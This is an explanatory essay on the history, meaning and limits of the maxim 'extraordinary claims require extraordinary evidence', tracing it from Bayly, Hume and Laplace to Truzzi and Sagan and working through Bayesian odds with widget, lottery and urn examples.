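# "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence": what the maxim means, how it is used, and when it misleads

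## Where does the saying come from, and what does it say?

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that the less likely a claim is to begin with, the stronger the evidence must be before a reasonable person accepts it. People quote the maxim most often against reports of the paranormal, such as telepathy or visits from alien spacecraft, but scientists also use it in arguments with each other, such as those over comet impacts or the inheritance of DNA. It is often called the Sagan standard, after the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who made it famous.

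The maxim reached most people through Sagan's essay collection *Broca's brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos*. In *Cosmos*, he used it when discussing whether extraterrestrials had visited Earth. Pigliucci, in *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, dates the episode to 14 December 1980. In the book, as Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Sagan was also discussing levitation, astral projection (the supposed travel of the mind outside the body) and the belief that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid.

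Just before the maxim, Sagan describes a debate between people who want to combat every doctrine that smells of pseudoscience and people who want to judge each issue on its merits, while leaving the burden of proof with whoever makes the proposal. Sagan favors judging case by case. He writes that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued," then begins the next sentence, which contains the maxim, with "But." The original passage therefore calls for investigating extraordinary claims as well as being hard to convince, while the popular version keeps only the second instruction.

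Sagan's conduct fits the longer version. He thought that the psychiatrist Ian Stevenson's research on reincarnation deserved "further inquiry", and he organised scientific meetings on UFOs and on Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that near-collisions between planets inspired ancient legends of catastrophe. He also refused to sign "Objections to Astrology", a public statement by scientists, because he found its tone authoritarian (Loxton, 2015, *Carl Sagan and the Dangers of Skepticism*). Deming concludes from the remark about Stevenson that Sagan must have found reincarnation plausible, but a person can think a claim very probably false and still think somebody ought to check it.

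### From prophets to psychics

Neither Sagan nor anyone else whose name now goes with the maxim invented it. O'Toole (2021), who traces quotations to their origins, lists close wordings from as early as 1708 in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*. The earliest on the list is by Benjamin Bayly, rector of a church in Bristol, who wrote of claims of divine inspiration: "These matters being very extraordinary, will require a very extraordinary proof." Bayly's *An essay on inspiration* covers two problems set out in its long title: what proofs a prophet needs for his own conviction, and what proofs he must then produce to convince the world.

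In 1740 another English clergyman, Arthur Ashley Sykes, wrote, "Every man has a right to demand extraordinary evidence for any extraordinary fact." David Hume published his essay on miracles, which many writers treat as the maxim's source, in 1748. Deming traces the maxim to Enlightenment criticism of miracles, especially Hume's. That account is too narrow, because by O'Toole's dates the formula was already in use within the Church of England.

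The French astronomer and mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a reason for it. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, the standard English translation), he wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the greater "the need of its being supported by strong proofs". He reasoned that when a witness reports an event, either it happened or the witness is lying or mistaken. Lies and mistakes occur at some rate whatever the subject. So the rarer the event, the larger the share of reports of it that are lies or mistakes, and the stronger the witness's evidence must be to outweigh those explanations.

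Laplace wrote this sentence more than once. O'Toole (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found the French text in a yearbook printed in 1811 and again in the *Essay* of 1814; in a later list he moves the first appearance to 1810. Writers often credit Laplace with a different line, that the weight of evidence must be proportioned to the *strangeness* of the facts. That line is a paraphrase by Théodore Flournoy, a Swiss psychologist who studied spirit mediums at the end of the nineteenth century. Psi Encyclopedia's *Théodore Flournoy* quotes him naming a "Principle of Laplace" and then restating it: "The weight of proof must be proportional to the strangeness of the fact." Flournoy had in mind a passage in which Laplace advised people not to deny phenomena merely because they were inexplicable, and to examine them more scrupulously the harder they were to admit. Flournoy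 paired this principle with a "Principle of Hamlet", which holds that everything is possible. Together, the two principles are nearly the same as the pair of sentences Sagan wrote some eighty years later.

In the nineteenth century the maxim appeared mostly in disputes between believers. The best collection of examples is *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, a 2012 Skepticblog article by Daniel Loxton, who writes on the history of scepticism. In 1824 the minister William Craig Brownlee used the maxim against the Quakers, writing that "extraordinary claims can rest only on extraordinary proofs" and that the Quakers' female prophets could neither work miracles nor predict anything. In 1856 the American clergyman William Gordon demanded that spiritualists, who said they were in touch with the dead, support their claims with "corresponding proof". In 1878 he used the maxim to defend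 Christianity, arguing that the miracles of the Bible were the extraordinary proof that Christianity's extraordinary claims required. Ely Zollars made the same case in 1895, arguing that Christ's miracles and fulfilled prophecies met the standard of proof for his claim to divinity.

The most striking example is from 1911, when James Coates wrote in a book defending photographs of spirits that "extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence", which is almost Sagan's wording. He added that he was supplying as much of that evidence as he had room for. Joseph Rinn, a businessman and amateur conjuror who spent decades exposing mediums, used his own version against people like Coates. He told the *New York Times* in 1906 that "wonderful phenomena need wonderful evidence in their support", and by 1911 he was adding that no medium had ever performed under conditions that ruled out fraud.

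Coates and Rinn agreed on the maxim but disagreed about whether a photograph of a ghost met its standard, and the maxim could not settle that question. Rinn's substantive argument was that fraud could also explain the evidence and that nobody had ruled it out.

### Truzzi or Sagan?

The modern use of the phrase starts with Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who helped to found the main American sceptics' organisation in 1976 and soon broke with it. In a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review*, which Skepticblog reprints, Truzzi wrote, "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." He compared a witness who reports seeing two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who reports seeing two men floating in the air. Truzzi allows that the first may be lying and the second telling the truth, but science still accepts the handshake on less evidence because accepting the floating men would mean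 rebuilding our whole view of nature.

Loxton's article says Sagan was using his version by 1974, a year before Truzzi, but this appears to be a mistake. The date rests on *Broca's Brain*, which Loxton cites from a 1993 reprint, and the book's copyright is 1979. Sagan's earliest documented use is in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Mullins's *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence* (2015) identified that citation, and O'Toole's later list confirms it. Unless an earlier printing of Sagan's essay is found, Truzzi's version came first by two years.

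Truzzi said that he had turned the thoughts of Hume and Laplace into the now popular phrase, and he complained that Sagan had made it "almost the war cry of some scoffers". Truzzi did use the phrase before Sagan, but he didn't coin the wording, since Brownlee had published a version in 1824 and Zollars wrote "Extraordinary claims always call for extraordinary proof" in 1895. Mullins notes that Truzzi and Sagan both had ties to Cornell University and guesses that one of them picked up the phrase from the other, which is plausible, though there's no record of it.

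Sagan's version replaced "proof" with "evidence", and some readers think this changes the meaning. Lighter (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, recalls a colleague who objected that ordinary proof is sufficient if it really is proof, because proof by definition compels acceptance, while evidence only supports a conclusion. Deming goes further and calls Truzzi's demand impossible to satisfy, because no empirical science delivers certainty. That reading is uncharitable, since Truzzi wrote about levels of proof in the same letter and so plainly thought that proof comes in degrees. "Evidence" is still the better word, because it doesn't imply certainty.

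### What the five words leave open

Whichever noun it uses, the maxim doesn't specify how to measure what is extraordinary, how much evidence would be enough, or what the evidence is required *for*.

Writers differ on what makes a claim extraordinary. Weinberg observes in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* that a claim can stand out for its novelty, usefulness or complexity, and that none of these necessarily changes how much evidence is needed to establish it. Truzzi, in a later article, called a thing extraordinary when it is unexpected, and conceded that this varies with a person's experience and background. Laplace was more exact. He wrote that we sort possible events into classes and call extraordinary those classes that contain very few events. Drawing the one white ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 black balls is therefore extraordinary, but drawing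 the number 475813 from an urn of a million numbered tickets is not, even though the chance is the same, because nothing sets that number apart from the others. Sagan offered no definition, as Deming complains.

Repeating the adjective suggests that the amount of evidence should somehow match the strangeness of the claim, but the two have no obvious common unit. Laplace thought some things so extraordinary "that nothing can balance their improbability", in which case no amount of evidence would be enough. Flournoy wrote that everybody would soon agree if one could put numbers on the strangeness of a fact, the weight of the evidence and the proper proportion between them, but he saw no way of doing so.

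Probability theory does offer a common unit, at least where the numbers are available. The tool is Bayes's rule, a theorem on how evidence should change the probability of a claim, and it is simplest when written in odds. It needs three terms:

- The *prior odds* are how likely the claim is compared with its denial, before the new evidence counts.
- The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.
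- The *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards.

The rule is a single multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose 10% of a factory's widgets are bad and the rest are good, and that 12% of the bad widgets and 4% of the good ones give off sparks. If an inspector picks up a widget and it sparks, how likely is it to be bad?

The prior odds of bad against good are 10 to 90, or 1:9. A bad widget is three times as likely to spark as a good one (12% against 4%), so the likelihood ratio is 3:1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3:9, or 1:3, which is a probability of 25%. Counting widgets gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 widgets, 100 are bad and 12 of those spark, while 900 are good and 36 of those spark, so 12 of the 48 sparking widgets are bad, or 25%.

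The spark is real evidence, since it raised the probability that the widget is bad from 10% to 25%, but it was too weak to make "bad" the more likely answer. That would have required a likelihood ratio above 9:1, enough to outweigh the prior odds against. In the maxim's case, an extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Reading the maxim this way also corrects the common mistake of speaking as though there were no evidence for an odd claim when the evidence is only insufficient.

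Whether 25% is enough depends on what the inspector wants to do. The maxim leaves out what the evidence is required for, and that omission does the most damage here. Evidence may be required for belief, action, publication or investigation, and the widget example shows how much these requirements differ.

The inspector should believe that the sparking widget is probably fine, but whether to scrap it also depends on costs. At odds of 1:3, scrapping the widget makes sense if shipping a bad one would cost more than three times as much as throwing away a good one. If the widgets go into aircraft, the inspector will scrap every one that sparks while believing that most of them are good. A quality report can record that the widget sparked, along with the two sparking rates, without misleading anyone. If a cheap test can determine whether a widget is bad, the sparking widgets are the obvious ones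 to test, even though the evidence is too weak to justify believing they are bad.

People have used the maxim in several of these senses, generally without saying which. The American deist Elihu Palmer was unusually careful in 1804 when he asked for extraordinary evidence "to induce me to believe extraordinary things". Truzzi's two witnesses are also about what to accept. But Deming quotes the journal editor Bernd Pulverer, who applied the maxim to scientific papers and said that those with extraordinary claims must "rise to an extraordinary level of validation". Deming also quotes the geologists Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman, who invoked it against the hypothesis that an impact from space set off a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. They warned that giving "spectacular stories" serious consideration uses up scientific credibility. Their use of the maxim sets a condition for considering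 a claim, rather than for believing it as Palmer's did.

Sagan may also have answered a question about what to investigate as if it were about what to believe. The television writer Bryce Zabel, in a recollection that Mind Matters (2021) reprints, describes asking him why he wanted to listen for radio signals from other civilisations but did not think UFOs worth investigating. Sagan, in this account, answered that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the claims he had seen came with very little. The dialogue is weak evidence, because it is one man's memory of an argument he was having. Sagan could have said that the UFO reports were so poor that a radio telescope was a better use of the time, but he would have had to defend that priority by comparing what each search might find and what it would cost.

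## What makes a claim extraordinary?

If an extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, someone still has to estimate those odds. Most people who quote the maxim never mention odds. They call a claim extraordinary because it goes against experience, conflicts with scientific theory, or has few believers. In hard cases, these tests give different answers. Ice goes against the experience of someone who has only lived in the tropics, but it is consistent with physics. Many people find telepathy less outlandish than a giant ape in the forest, although telepathy would conflict with far more of science.

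### Contrary to uniform experience

David Hume's argument in *Of Miracles* (Hume, 1910, the Harvard Classics edition) is about testimony, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, so a wise person believes in proportion to the evidence. Where experience is mixed, we deduct the smaller number of cases from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one leave us fairly sure.
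2. We trust witnesses for the same reason that we trust anything else, which is that their reports have usually turned out to match the facts.
3. When a witness reports something unusual, our experience of witnesses pulls against our experience of the world. The more unusual the event, the more force the report loses.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature, and we know the laws of nature from uniform experience. The case against any miracle is therefore as complete as a case from experience can be.
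5. So testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. We must then subtract the weaker side from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.

Hume argues in the second half of the essay that no actual report has come near this standard. He says that people enjoy wonders and like to spread them, that religious zeal strengthens this tendency, and that the miracles of rival religions count as evidence against each other.

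Hume separates miracles from marvels, which are merely rare. A healthy man's sudden death is a marvel at most, because people have seen it happen. A dead man's return to life is a miracle because nobody has observed one "in any age or country". The difficult case is an Indian prince who has never seen ice and refuses to believe the first reports of it. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", but he also needs to avoid concluding that the prince should never believe in ice. He answers that ice isn't contrary to the prince's experience, only unlike it, since the prince has never seen water in a cold country. Ice is therefore a marvel, and strong enough testimony can establish it.

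The example was already well known. John Locke had told of a king of Siam who believed a Dutch ambassador's stories until he heard that water in Holland could grow hard enough to carry an elephant. The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, notes that Hume left the problem out of his first edition and added the prince in 1750. Earman argues that Hume's answer fails. If the prince's own experience counts, it is as uniform against ice as ours is against resurrection. If the experience of all humankind counts, the prince can learn of it only through testimony, which is what he is trying to judge. And if our species arose in a hot part of Africa, all of humankind was once in the prince's position. George Campbell, who replied to Hume in 1762, made the related complaint that histories are full of reported miracles, so experience looks uniform only to someone who has already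 rejected those reports.

Hume's examples suggest that he wasn't relying on uniform experience alone. In one, authors in every language agree that the whole earth went dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers find the same tradition everywhere. Hume says that philosophers should accept the darkness and look for its cause. In the other, all historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on that date, was buried for a month and then returned to rule for three more years. Hume would conclude that somebody had staged her death. Nobody has ever seen either kind of event, so uniform experience is equally against both. Hume accepts the darkness because nature decays in many other ways, and he rejects the queen's return because "the knavery and folly of men" could so easily produce such a story. He is judging how well each claim fits with other knowledge and how easily the evidence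 could have arisen if the claim were false, neither of which can be settled by counting past cases.

Treating uniform experience as complete proof creates a further problem. Earman reads Hume as holding that once enough cases have all gone the same way, the probability of an exception is zero. No later evidence could then raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Physicists don't reason like this: they have observed enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still spend money on experiments to look for proton decay.

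Hume's contemporary Richard Price, a minister who published the work of Thomas Bayes, made the same point with a solid object that lands on the same face a million times running. Price said that this leaves "only a probability, not a certainty" that it will do so again. On Bayes's assumptions, if an outcome has occurred in all *n* trials so far, the probability that it will occur in the next is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

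For a million throws, the probability is 1,000,001/1,000,002, which leaves roughly one chance in a million of an exception. As long as that chance is above zero, a miracle differs from a marvel only in degree, and good enough evidence can overcome the improbability of either.

Scholars dispute whether Hume held the extreme view. He writes of weighing "proof against proof", which makes no sense if each proof is a certainty. Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, distinguishes two readings. On one, uniform experience is strong evidence, but testimony could in principle defeat it. On the other, uniform experience is decisive. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, defends Hume against Earman, and Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, still calls both the interpretation and the assessment of the argument highly controversial.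 Only the milder reading is useful for the maxim, because asking for extraordinary evidence is pointless if no evidence could be enough.

### Contradicted by matching observations

Deming believes that Hume had already defined "extraordinary" exactly. On Deming's reading, a claim is extraordinary when a very large number of observations contradict it, and extraordinary evidence is a still larger number of observations in its favour. If people have watched lead fall a million times, by this standard they would need to see it float a million and one times to establish that lead floats. Counting observations is a poor way to weigh evidence, since one observation can outweigh a million if it would almost never occur were the claim false. But Deming's account of what makes a *claim* extraordinary doesn't depend on weighing evidence this way.

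In that account, the contrary observations must be of the "exact antithesis" of the claim. People had seen countless heavy objects fall before anyone built an aircraft, but those objects had no wings or engines, so Deming considers the claim that a heavy machine could fly merely novel, not extraordinary. He treats cold fusion, the supposed release of nuclear energy in a tabletop apparatus at ordinary temperatures, the same way. It would be extraordinary only if the experiment had already failed very many times in conditions "identical in all respects". If even one parameter has changed, he writes, the balance is "one-to-zero" in favour of heat rather than a thousand to one against it.

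This protects new ideas from people who use the maxim against anything unfamiliar, as Deming intends, but it also protects every other claim. No two trials are identical in all respects, since they take place at different times and usually in different places with different equipment. If a yogi says he can float, nobody has a thousand observations of this yogi failing to float this morning. His first reported success would count as one observation for levitation and none against, so levitation would no longer be extraordinary. Earman raises the same difficulty for Hume, who also appeals to cases where "all the circumstances are the same".

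Deming could reply that only relevant differences count, such as whether a thing has an engine, and not the day of the week. This is sensible, and it keeps observations of falling objects from counting against aircraft. But knowing which differences are relevant takes a theory of what makes things fall or fly, and that theory rests on observations of many things that didn't match exactly. Deming would then have to count those observations against the yogi, and against cold fusion too, unless somebody could explain why the new apparatus should affect atomic nuclei. The "one" in one-to-zero is also the disputed experiment, so counting it assumes that the experimenters really did measure excess heat.

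Deming's definition also differs from Hume's. In his footnote on the Indian prince, Hume says freezing "may be denominated extraordinary, and requires a pretty strong testimony", even though the prince has never seen water fail to freeze in the cold. On Deming's rule, ice would be one more novelty with a score of one to zero. But Deming says earlier in his paper that a person from the tropics would regard ice as an extraordinary claim.

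### Unexpected in the light of theory

In *On the Extraordinary* (Truzzi, 1978), Marcello Truzzi distinguishes what surprises people in general from what accepted science gives us reason not to expect. An adult thirty inches tall would astonish most people, but biologists know that such people can exist. Conversely, villagers may see nothing odd about a local animal that a visiting zoologist believes to be extinct. Truzzi says that for scientific questions, only surprise relative to scientific theory should make a claim extraordinary, and that this surprise comes in degrees.

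He also separates events from explanations, since either can be ordinary or extraordinary:

| | Ordinary explanation | Extraordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary event** | Routine science | The gods caused a crop failure |
| **Extraordinary event** | A "monster" is a rare mutation | Telepathy produced a run of correct guesses |

Truzzi says scientists should first ask whether anything unusual happened. If so, they should try ordinary explanations, such as the unconscious cues that let a horse called Lady Wonder appear to read minds. They should turn to extraordinary explanations only if the ordinary ones fail, and they must then consider all the plausible ones. Ruling out chance and trickery wouldn't establish telepathy, because other extraordinary explanations would remain, and Truzzi includes demonic possession among them. He excludes extraordinary explanations of ordinary events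 because a simpler explanation will do.

Many disputed claims combine an event with an explanation. "Telepathy exists" includes the claim that some people guess hidden cards better than chance and the claim that thoughts pass directly between minds. An experiment can make the first claim very probable and leave the second about as doubtful as before.

Truzzi also judges events, witnesses and narratives separately, which people often neglect to do. He calls events ordinary or extraordinary, witnesses credible or non-credible, and narratives plausible or implausible, and he objects to critics who infer from the strangeness of an event that the witness must be a fraud. In Bayes's rule, the event determines the prior odds, while the witness and the narrative determine the likelihood ratio. Truzzi is right that these are different inputs, but the rule combines them, and the strangeness of an event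 does make fraud or error a more likely explanation of the report, as Laplace showed. A critic may therefore say that fraud is the more likely explanation without having caught anyone cheating. But the critic can't claim on that basis alone that fraud has been proved or that further experiments aren't worth looking at.

Truzzi considers telepathy a more extraordinary claim than Bigfoot. He says many scientists find parapsychology more reasonable than the search for a giant ape, and he thinks they make this mistake because monsters feel bizarre. Bigfoot would only add one more species of ape to zoology, while telepathy would force psychologists to rethink much of their subject. Precognition, the direct perception of future events, might force physicists to revise their ideas of space and time.

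He is right about the feeling, but how much a claim would change science is not the same as how improbable it is. Bigfoot would threaten no important theory, yet a population of giant apes in North America ought to have left bodies, and the lack of one is a good reason for doubt. Truzzi's other example was Michel Gauquelin, who claimed to have found correlations between astronomical and biological facts. A prominent critic told Truzzi that he found these less likely than parapsychology. Truzzi put this down to guilt by association with astrology, since Gauquelin had proposed no cause and so contradicted no theory. But a real correlation needs some explanation, whether or not its discoverer offers one. If every available explanation is either a mistake in the data or something very strange, the correlation is improbable too.

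### Contrary to what most people think

Many people who invoke the maxim call a claim extraordinary when it contradicts the experts, or nearly everybody. In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the software developer Hal Finney argued that we should start from the majority view and leave it only for good and convincing reasons, because people tend to be overconfident and the biases of a varied crowd partly cancel out. He reasoned that if extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, then departing from the majority requires "a high degree of justification", and that finding our own opinion sound isn't enough.

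Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks this attitude in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* under the name "modest epistemology". One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan, which he had said in a footnote to an earlier paper was keeping money too tight. In the book he calls the bank's policy before 2013 "utterly deranged" and says that it cost Japan trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky is not an economist, and he raises the modest objection himself. How likely is it that the professionals running a rich country's central bank would make so large a mistake, and that an outsider could be confident they had? He answers that he didn't have to know more economics than the bank, because he had found people who did by reading economics blogs, in particular the economist Scott Sumner. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began to create money on a huge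 scale. Yudkowsky says that output had been trending downward before then, and that real growth of 2.3% followed immediately.

David Thorstad, who quotes these passages in *Epistemics* (2023), regards this as an extraordinary claim with very little support. He relies on Matthew Barnett, who checked the official figures and found that Japanese output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. Output grew by about 2% in 2013, with no visible change in trend after Kuroda arrived, and unemployment kept falling at the same rate as before. Sumner himself believed the new policy had raised output but thought "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive.

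Thorstad has the better argument about the evidence. One year's growth couldn't show much about the cost of past policy even if the trend had changed, and it hadn't. It is less clear that disagreeing with the bank made the claim extraordinary. The idea that a central bank sometimes keeps money too tight isn't strange, and Sumner, a professional economist, thought this one had. Yudkowsky was siding with some experts against others, and Finney's principle doesn't specify whether the relevant majority consists of central bankers, economists or the public. The claim that the policy cost trillions was much stronger and needed its own evidence, and Yudkowsky's chosen expert didn't support it.

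A large majority can also know very little. Most people would guess that a man they had never met has brown eyes, but he can see in a mirror that they are blue. Disagreement matters when the people who disagree with you have evidence or skill that you lack. Frances applies this to his own profession in *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* He argues that philosophers know they are no better than their colleagues at finding the truth, so many of them are irrational to hold views that most specialists reject.

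*Extraordinary claims*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, suggests that expert opinion is best treated as evidence. If scientists would rarely agree on a certain kind of claim unless it was true, their agreement is fairly strong evidence for it, and by the same reasoning their rejection can be evidence against it. Expert opinion can instead be included in the prior odds, as long as it is counted only once. A sceptic who calls a claim extraordinary *because* experts reject it, and then cites their rejection as a further reason for doubt, has counted the same evidence twice.

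### Low prior odds

Bayes's rule requires a number for a claim's prior odds, whether or not the claim is strange, revolutionary or unpopular. People usually estimate those odds from how often similar claims have turned out to be true. The group of similar cases is called the reference class, and a claim can be ordinary in one class and extraordinary in another.

Arbital's example is the claim that adding a lot of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere will warm the earth, considered before anyone has looked at the temperature record. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so more of it should trap more heat. But summers in Freedonia, an imaginary country, have never averaged more than 30°C. Suppose its records cover 200 years. The formula used for Price's million throws then gives a 1 in 202 chance that next summer will break that limit. A Freedonian who treats the prediction of hotter summers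 as a question about summers in Freedonia will start with odds of 1:201 and ask for extraordinary evidence, while a physicist who treats it as a question about what happens when an infrared-absorbing gas builds up will start with odds in its favour.

Arbital sides with the physicist for two reasons. The behaviour of carbon dioxide molecules is far more regular than the weather, and scientists can measure it far more precisely. The molecules' behaviour also comes earlier in the chain of causes, since a change in the air can alter Freedonia's summers, but past summers can't alter how much infrared light the gas lets through. Somebody who expects no warming has to make an additional claim, for example that plants will grow faster and absorb all the extra carbon dioxide. That could be true, but it needs its own evidence. *My footnote about global warming* (2018) reaches the same conclusion from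 the history of the subject. The chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out that basic physics and chemistry virtually require the effect, so the footnote argues that disbelief needs "a powerful argument".

The reasoning supports warming in general, but not any particular amount. A forecast of exactly three degrees by a certain date is more detailed, and Arbital counts a claim as extraordinary if it adds unsupported detail or conflicts with deep regularities. Arbital would ultimately derive both criteria from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses higher prior odds, but it doesn't carry out the derivation.

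Several things that often make people call a claim extraordinary have no effect on its prior odds. Global warming would have enormous consequences and be expensive to prevent, but neither affects whether greenhouse gases trap heat. A motive to lie doesn't change the prior odds either. A stranger who offers to rent you an apartment in New York may be running a scam, so their word is weak evidence, but owning an apartment there is ordinary.

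There is an obvious objection to treating low prior odds as the mark of an extraordinary claim. Any particular ticket in a large lottery is very unlikely to win, yet we believe the newspaper when it prints the winning number. Price used examples like this against Hume. Suppose that there are a million tickets and that the paper prints the right number 99% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong ones. The prior odds that ticket 475813 has won are 1:999,999. If it has won, the paper will print that number with probability 0.99. If another ticket has won, the paper will print 475813 only if it makes an error and also happens to land on that one number out of 999,999 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore

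$$\frac{0.99}{0.01/999{,}999} \approx 99{,}000{,}000$$

Multiplying this by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 99:1 in favour. The newspaper report is extraordinarily strong evidence for this claim, even though it looks ordinary, so the example fits the rule.

Low prior odds are thus not enough to make a witness unbelievable. The philosopher Robert Fogelin suggested otherwise with the example of Henry, who keeps telling people about the celebrities he has met. Lydia McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, argues that the number of separate stories is what ruins Henry's credibility. One unlikely meeting is like one lottery win, which does happen to people, while a series of unconnected meetings is like the same person winning again and again.

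The mathematics requires only prior odds, and the other definitions help estimate them. Hume's test uses how often a thing has happened, and Deming is right that this record means little if the old cases differ from the new one in relevant ways. Truzzi's test uses theory, which is how we know which differences are relevant, and informed opinion is a reasonable substitute for people who can't judge the theory themselves. None of this settles which reference class to use, but people who disagree about whether a claim is extraordinary can at least say which class they have in mind. The Indian prince's class was water in his own country, where it had never turned solid. As Earman points out, the prince must also have seen steam turn to water and molten metal harden as they cooled. If his class had been all cooling substances, ice would have been only a mild surprise.

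## How strong must the evidence be?

Once a claim has prior odds, Bayes's rule fixes how strong the evidence for it must be. The claim becomes more likely than not exactly when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is false})} > \text{prior odds against the claim}$$

The sparking widgets fell short of this. If half of the bad widgets sparked and only 5% of the good ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 10:1. With prior odds of 9:1 against a widget being bad, a sparking widget would then have a 53% chance of being bad. "More likely than not" is a low standard, and a stricter one requires a proportionally higher likelihood ratio. Being 99% sure of a claim requires a ratio 99 times as large as the prior odds against it.

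The top of the fraction can't be greater than 1, because it is a probability, so the fraction can be large only if the bottom is small. Suppose Bob believes that aliens teleport into houses at night and leave bookcases behind. He visits a friend, notices a new bookcase and offers it as evidence. The chance that the friend would have bought one since Bob's last visit is perhaps 1%. If the aliens exist, the chance that they would have picked this house is perhaps 50%. The bookcase is therefore 50 times as likely if Bob is right, so it is evidence for his belief. But if the prior odds of bookcase aliens were 1:1,000,000,000, the bookcase raises them only to 1:20,000,000.

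Bob can revise his theory so that the aliens were certain to visit this friend, but that only doubles the ratio to 100:1. He needs an observation that would almost never occur without aliens. Even to reach odds of 1:100, at which a cautious person might start to pay attention, he needs one that would occur without aliens at most once in ten million tries.

Like the spark, the bookcase is still evidence, and weak evidence can add up. If Bob found new bookcases in six houses, each with a ratio of 50:1, the combined ratio would be about 15.6 billion to one and the odds would favour aliens by about 16:1. This assumes that nobody is playing a prank and that the six purchases would otherwise be unrelated, which they might not be if the local furniture shop were having a sale. But a person who dismisses each bookcase as insufficient will be as confident after the sixth house as before the first,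 and won't think to look for a sale or a prankster.

### A million and one observations

Multiplying ratios gives a very different answer from Deming's rule, which requires more observations in favour of a claim than against it. Suppose again that people have watched lead fall a million times. Deming's rule would then require at least a million and one observations of lead floating. Laplace's rule, used earlier for Price's million throws, gives an exception on the next trial a probability of 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 1,000,002. If three people independently report that a piece of lead floated, and each report is 100 times as likely if it did as if it didn't, their combined ratio is 1,000,000:1, which brings the odds to about even. A fourth report of the same quality would make the odds about 100:1 in favour.

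The witnesses needn't be reliable in the everyday sense. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, argued against Hume in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can establish any miracle if each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that it is enough for each witness to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't, which is a weaker condition. Suppose each would report floating lead 90% of the time if it had floated and 60% of the time if it hadn't. Most of us would call such witnesses useless, yet each contributes a ratio of 1.5:1, and 35 of them would outweigh the million cases of falling lead. The calculation depends heavily on the witnesses being independent, since their ratios can't be multiplied in this way if they have compared notes.

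Earman also reprints an anonymous 1699 essay that tried to calculate the value of agreeing witnesses. By its method, if each witness gives five-sixths of certainty, two give odds of 35:1 and three give 215:1. But the calculation leaves out prior odds, so the result is the same whether the witnesses report a ship's arrival or a resurrection.

Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, questions the million uniform cases. We know about most past events only because somebody told us, so the million cases are really a million reports of falling lead. The absence of any exception among them shows that exceptions and false reports of exceptions are both rare, to about the same degree. A single report of floating lead is therefore about as likely to be true as false. In Palonen's model, the probability that the lead floated settles near 50%, however many ordinary reports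 there are. Three earlier reports of exceptions known to be false would reduce it to roughly 20%.

The result depends on assuming that witnesses are equally likely to misreport common and uncommon events. There is a good reason to assume otherwise, although Palonen suspects that doing so would be biased. People who say that lead fell may be repeating what everyone expects without having looked, so we can't infer much from their accuracy about how often people invent or imagine the opposite. Even Price, who was arguing against Hume, thought that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive.

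### The lottery and the urn

Price had studied the mathematics of evidence more closely than almost anyone of his time. Stigler (2018) argues in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price took on Bayes's unfinished essay partly to refute Hume on miracles, although he didn't say so openly until 1767. His main objection to Hume was that we believe extremely improbable things every day on ordinary testimony, and his best example was lotteries.

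By Hume's test, the newspaper in the earlier lottery example shouldn't have convinced anyone that ticket 475813 had won. The newspaper is wrong one time in a hundred and the ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so a false report would be far less remarkable than the win.

But a small change to the example makes Hume right. An urn holds 999,999 white balls and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball, and a witness who gets the colour right 99% of the time says that it was black. The prior odds and the reliability of the witness are the same as in the lottery, but the conclusion is the opposite:

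| | Lottery | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| **Report** | Ticket 475813 won | The black ball came out |
| **Prior odds** | 1:999,999 | 1:999,999 |
| **Chance of this report if true** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Chance of this report if false** | About 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| **Likelihood ratio** | About 99 million to one | 99:1 |
| **Posterior odds** | 99:1 | About 1:10,000 |

The newspaper's mistakes are spread over 999,999 wrong numbers, but a witness who misreports a white ball can only say "black". In a million draws, the witness would say "black" about 10,000 times when the ball was white and about once when it was black.

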